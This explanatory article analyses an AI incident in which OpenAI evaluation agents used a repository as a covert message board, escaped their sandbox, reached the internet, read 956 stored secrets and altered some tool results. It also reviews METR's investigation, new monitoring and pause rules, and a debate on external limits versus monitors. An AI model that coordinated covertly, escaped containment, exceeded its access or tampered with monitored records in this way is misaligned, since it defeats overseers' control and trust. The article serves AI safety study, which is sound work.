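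The OpenAI staff who investigated the June alert had already found that agents were using the repository as a message board. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage were not aware of the board or the significance of the messages. They focused their repairs on the compromised repository. The evaluation's focus on hacking skills probably also mattered, because suspicious network activity is easy to dismiss as part of such a test.

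Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI largely agrees, accepting in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI also had better monitors that it wasn't using on these evaluations. It already ran chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, which can be lower because of cost or negligence. A company can improve its monitors without becoming safer if they don't cover its riskiest work.

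The activity resumed because the July repairs closed known routes but did not change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the main model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet without permission. Wiping the repository removed the old messages but did not retrain the model. Agents regained internet access less than 47 hours after the rebuilt repository came online.

The final stop was also slow, with five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first stopped runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. The longer an operator takes to halt capable components, the less it can trust the tools for halting them. The extra model version that turned up six days after the reported shutdown shows why operators need a complete inventory of components to stop them all.

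### What the outside investigation covered

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a partial check on this account. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly from 7 to 13 July.

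The agreed scope did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or confirm its claims. The timeline of alerts and stops therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's own records.

There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the agents' activity was also missing from the data. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It also says that it wanted companies to stay willing to invite outsiders, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its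 findings.

The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether agents have altered the records used to monitor them. METR found that agents had altered some tool results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations it saw were only small tests, but it could not rule out others. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the monitors read different records from the ones METR received, but neither report establishes whether they did. Control layers should therefore record tool calls somewhere the component cannot write.

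### New monitoring and pauses

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in Astra's class, it also requires monitoring for every other use with tools.

OpenAI pages staff at any hour for the most serious alerts, and expects staff to pause the activity if they are still unsure after the 30-minute check. It is also building software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and tools to stop every run of a given type across the company. New rules will specify who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. Changes to isolation include separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider computing cluster.

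According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a company statement from August, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of preliminary signs that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. A pause gives engineers time to make repairs, but it doesn't show that the repairs work.

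Most of the evidence in OpenAI's August reports comes from applying controls to the incident after it happened. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged staff more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests, a second model that reviews tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. Running agents with the harness and standing instructions of OpenAI's products could also reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

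These results are promising, but OpenAI produced all of them itself and already knew what it was looking for. It had also used hindsight to make its retrospective monitoring better at detecting this kind of behaviour. The hundredfold reduction reflects changes to both the harness and the instructions, so it doesn't show how much protection would remain if a model ignored the instructions.

Earlier detection would help only if someone acted on it. Under the 30-minute rule, staff who were still unsure about the 19 July alert should have paused the runs by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. But the rule might not have changed the June decision, because it applies only when staff are unsure. In June, staff had investigated the alert, identified its source and mistakenly judged that the evaluation could continue.

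### Do external limits depend less on capability?

One reading of this evidence is that companies should rely more on limiting components' permissions and effects, and less on judging the components themselves. Checking whether an account is on an approved list is no harder when the payment agent runs on a very capable model than when it runs on a weak one. In Engels and colleagues' terms, a correct permission check would put the component on the flat part of the curve, where more ability brings no further success. More ability can still help a component get past a monitor that has to recognise clever deception.

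The incident offers some support. Hugging Face says it cut the agents off from its systems on 13 July, and METR's transcripts agree with that account. The cutoff worked even though Hugging Face did not yet know the agents were OpenAI's, and it did not depend on the agents' willingness to stop. However, it came after the breach, and the agents remained active inside OpenAI's systems.

The opposing view is that capable components will find gaps in any real implementation. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but agents still escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws. The company now warns that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". The guarantees that Zhan and colleagues prove for Airlock apply to faults that do not adapt to evade it, so they do not cover components that search for gaps.

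The problem gets worse with more agents. Even if each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a gap, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents will find it. If agents can share what they find, one agent's discovery lets all of them through. Several independent layers make a breach less likely, but not if a single shared service lets agents bypass them all.

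As components become more capable, operators may also loosen the limits on them. A company gets more work from its payment agent by letting it pay forty suppliers instead of two. The permission check still works as designed, but it blocks fewer payments, so a fault could do more damage.

The July incident fits both readings. The repository was reachable from inside the sandbox and had its own internet connection, so the system lacked complete mediation. Someone who favours external limits can say that OpenAI left a route open. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI's engineers believed they had controlled that route, and that other companies will make similar mistakes. In practice, the two sides disagree about how quickly designers can find and close such routes compared with how quickly components can find them, which controlled tests could measure.

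| Test | Result that would favour external limits | Result that would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Several generations of models attack the same gateway, with repairs after each round | Successful attacks become rarer, even with stronger models | Each generation finds new ways through at the same rate or faster |
| Monitors and permission limits face the same range of models | Permission limits lose much less effectiveness as models improve | Both lose effectiveness at a similar rate |
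| Engineers trace the cause of every successful attack | Most used a route that designers had left outside the control layer | Many used flaws in small gateways that engineers had checked carefully |
| Operators halt components that are trying to evade the stop | Stopping times stay the same as models improve | Stopping times grow, or some components survive |

The models would need real freedom to search for gaps, inside an outer barrier that does not depend on the gateway under test. These tests should also include groups of components, since components that stop reliably alone may not do so together. *Comprehension Audits* reports that nobody has yet demonstrated a full safety case (a structured argument with evidence) that such controls are sufficient for powerful models that may be working against their operators.

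The tests would also have to be large. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds, testers would need about 3,000 attempts, all of them unsuccessful. Even that rate would be too high for a system with 1,200 agents. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its sandboxes continuously, which could supply enough attempts. If it published the results for each generation of models, other companies could see whether the repairs were keeping up with the models' growing capabilities.
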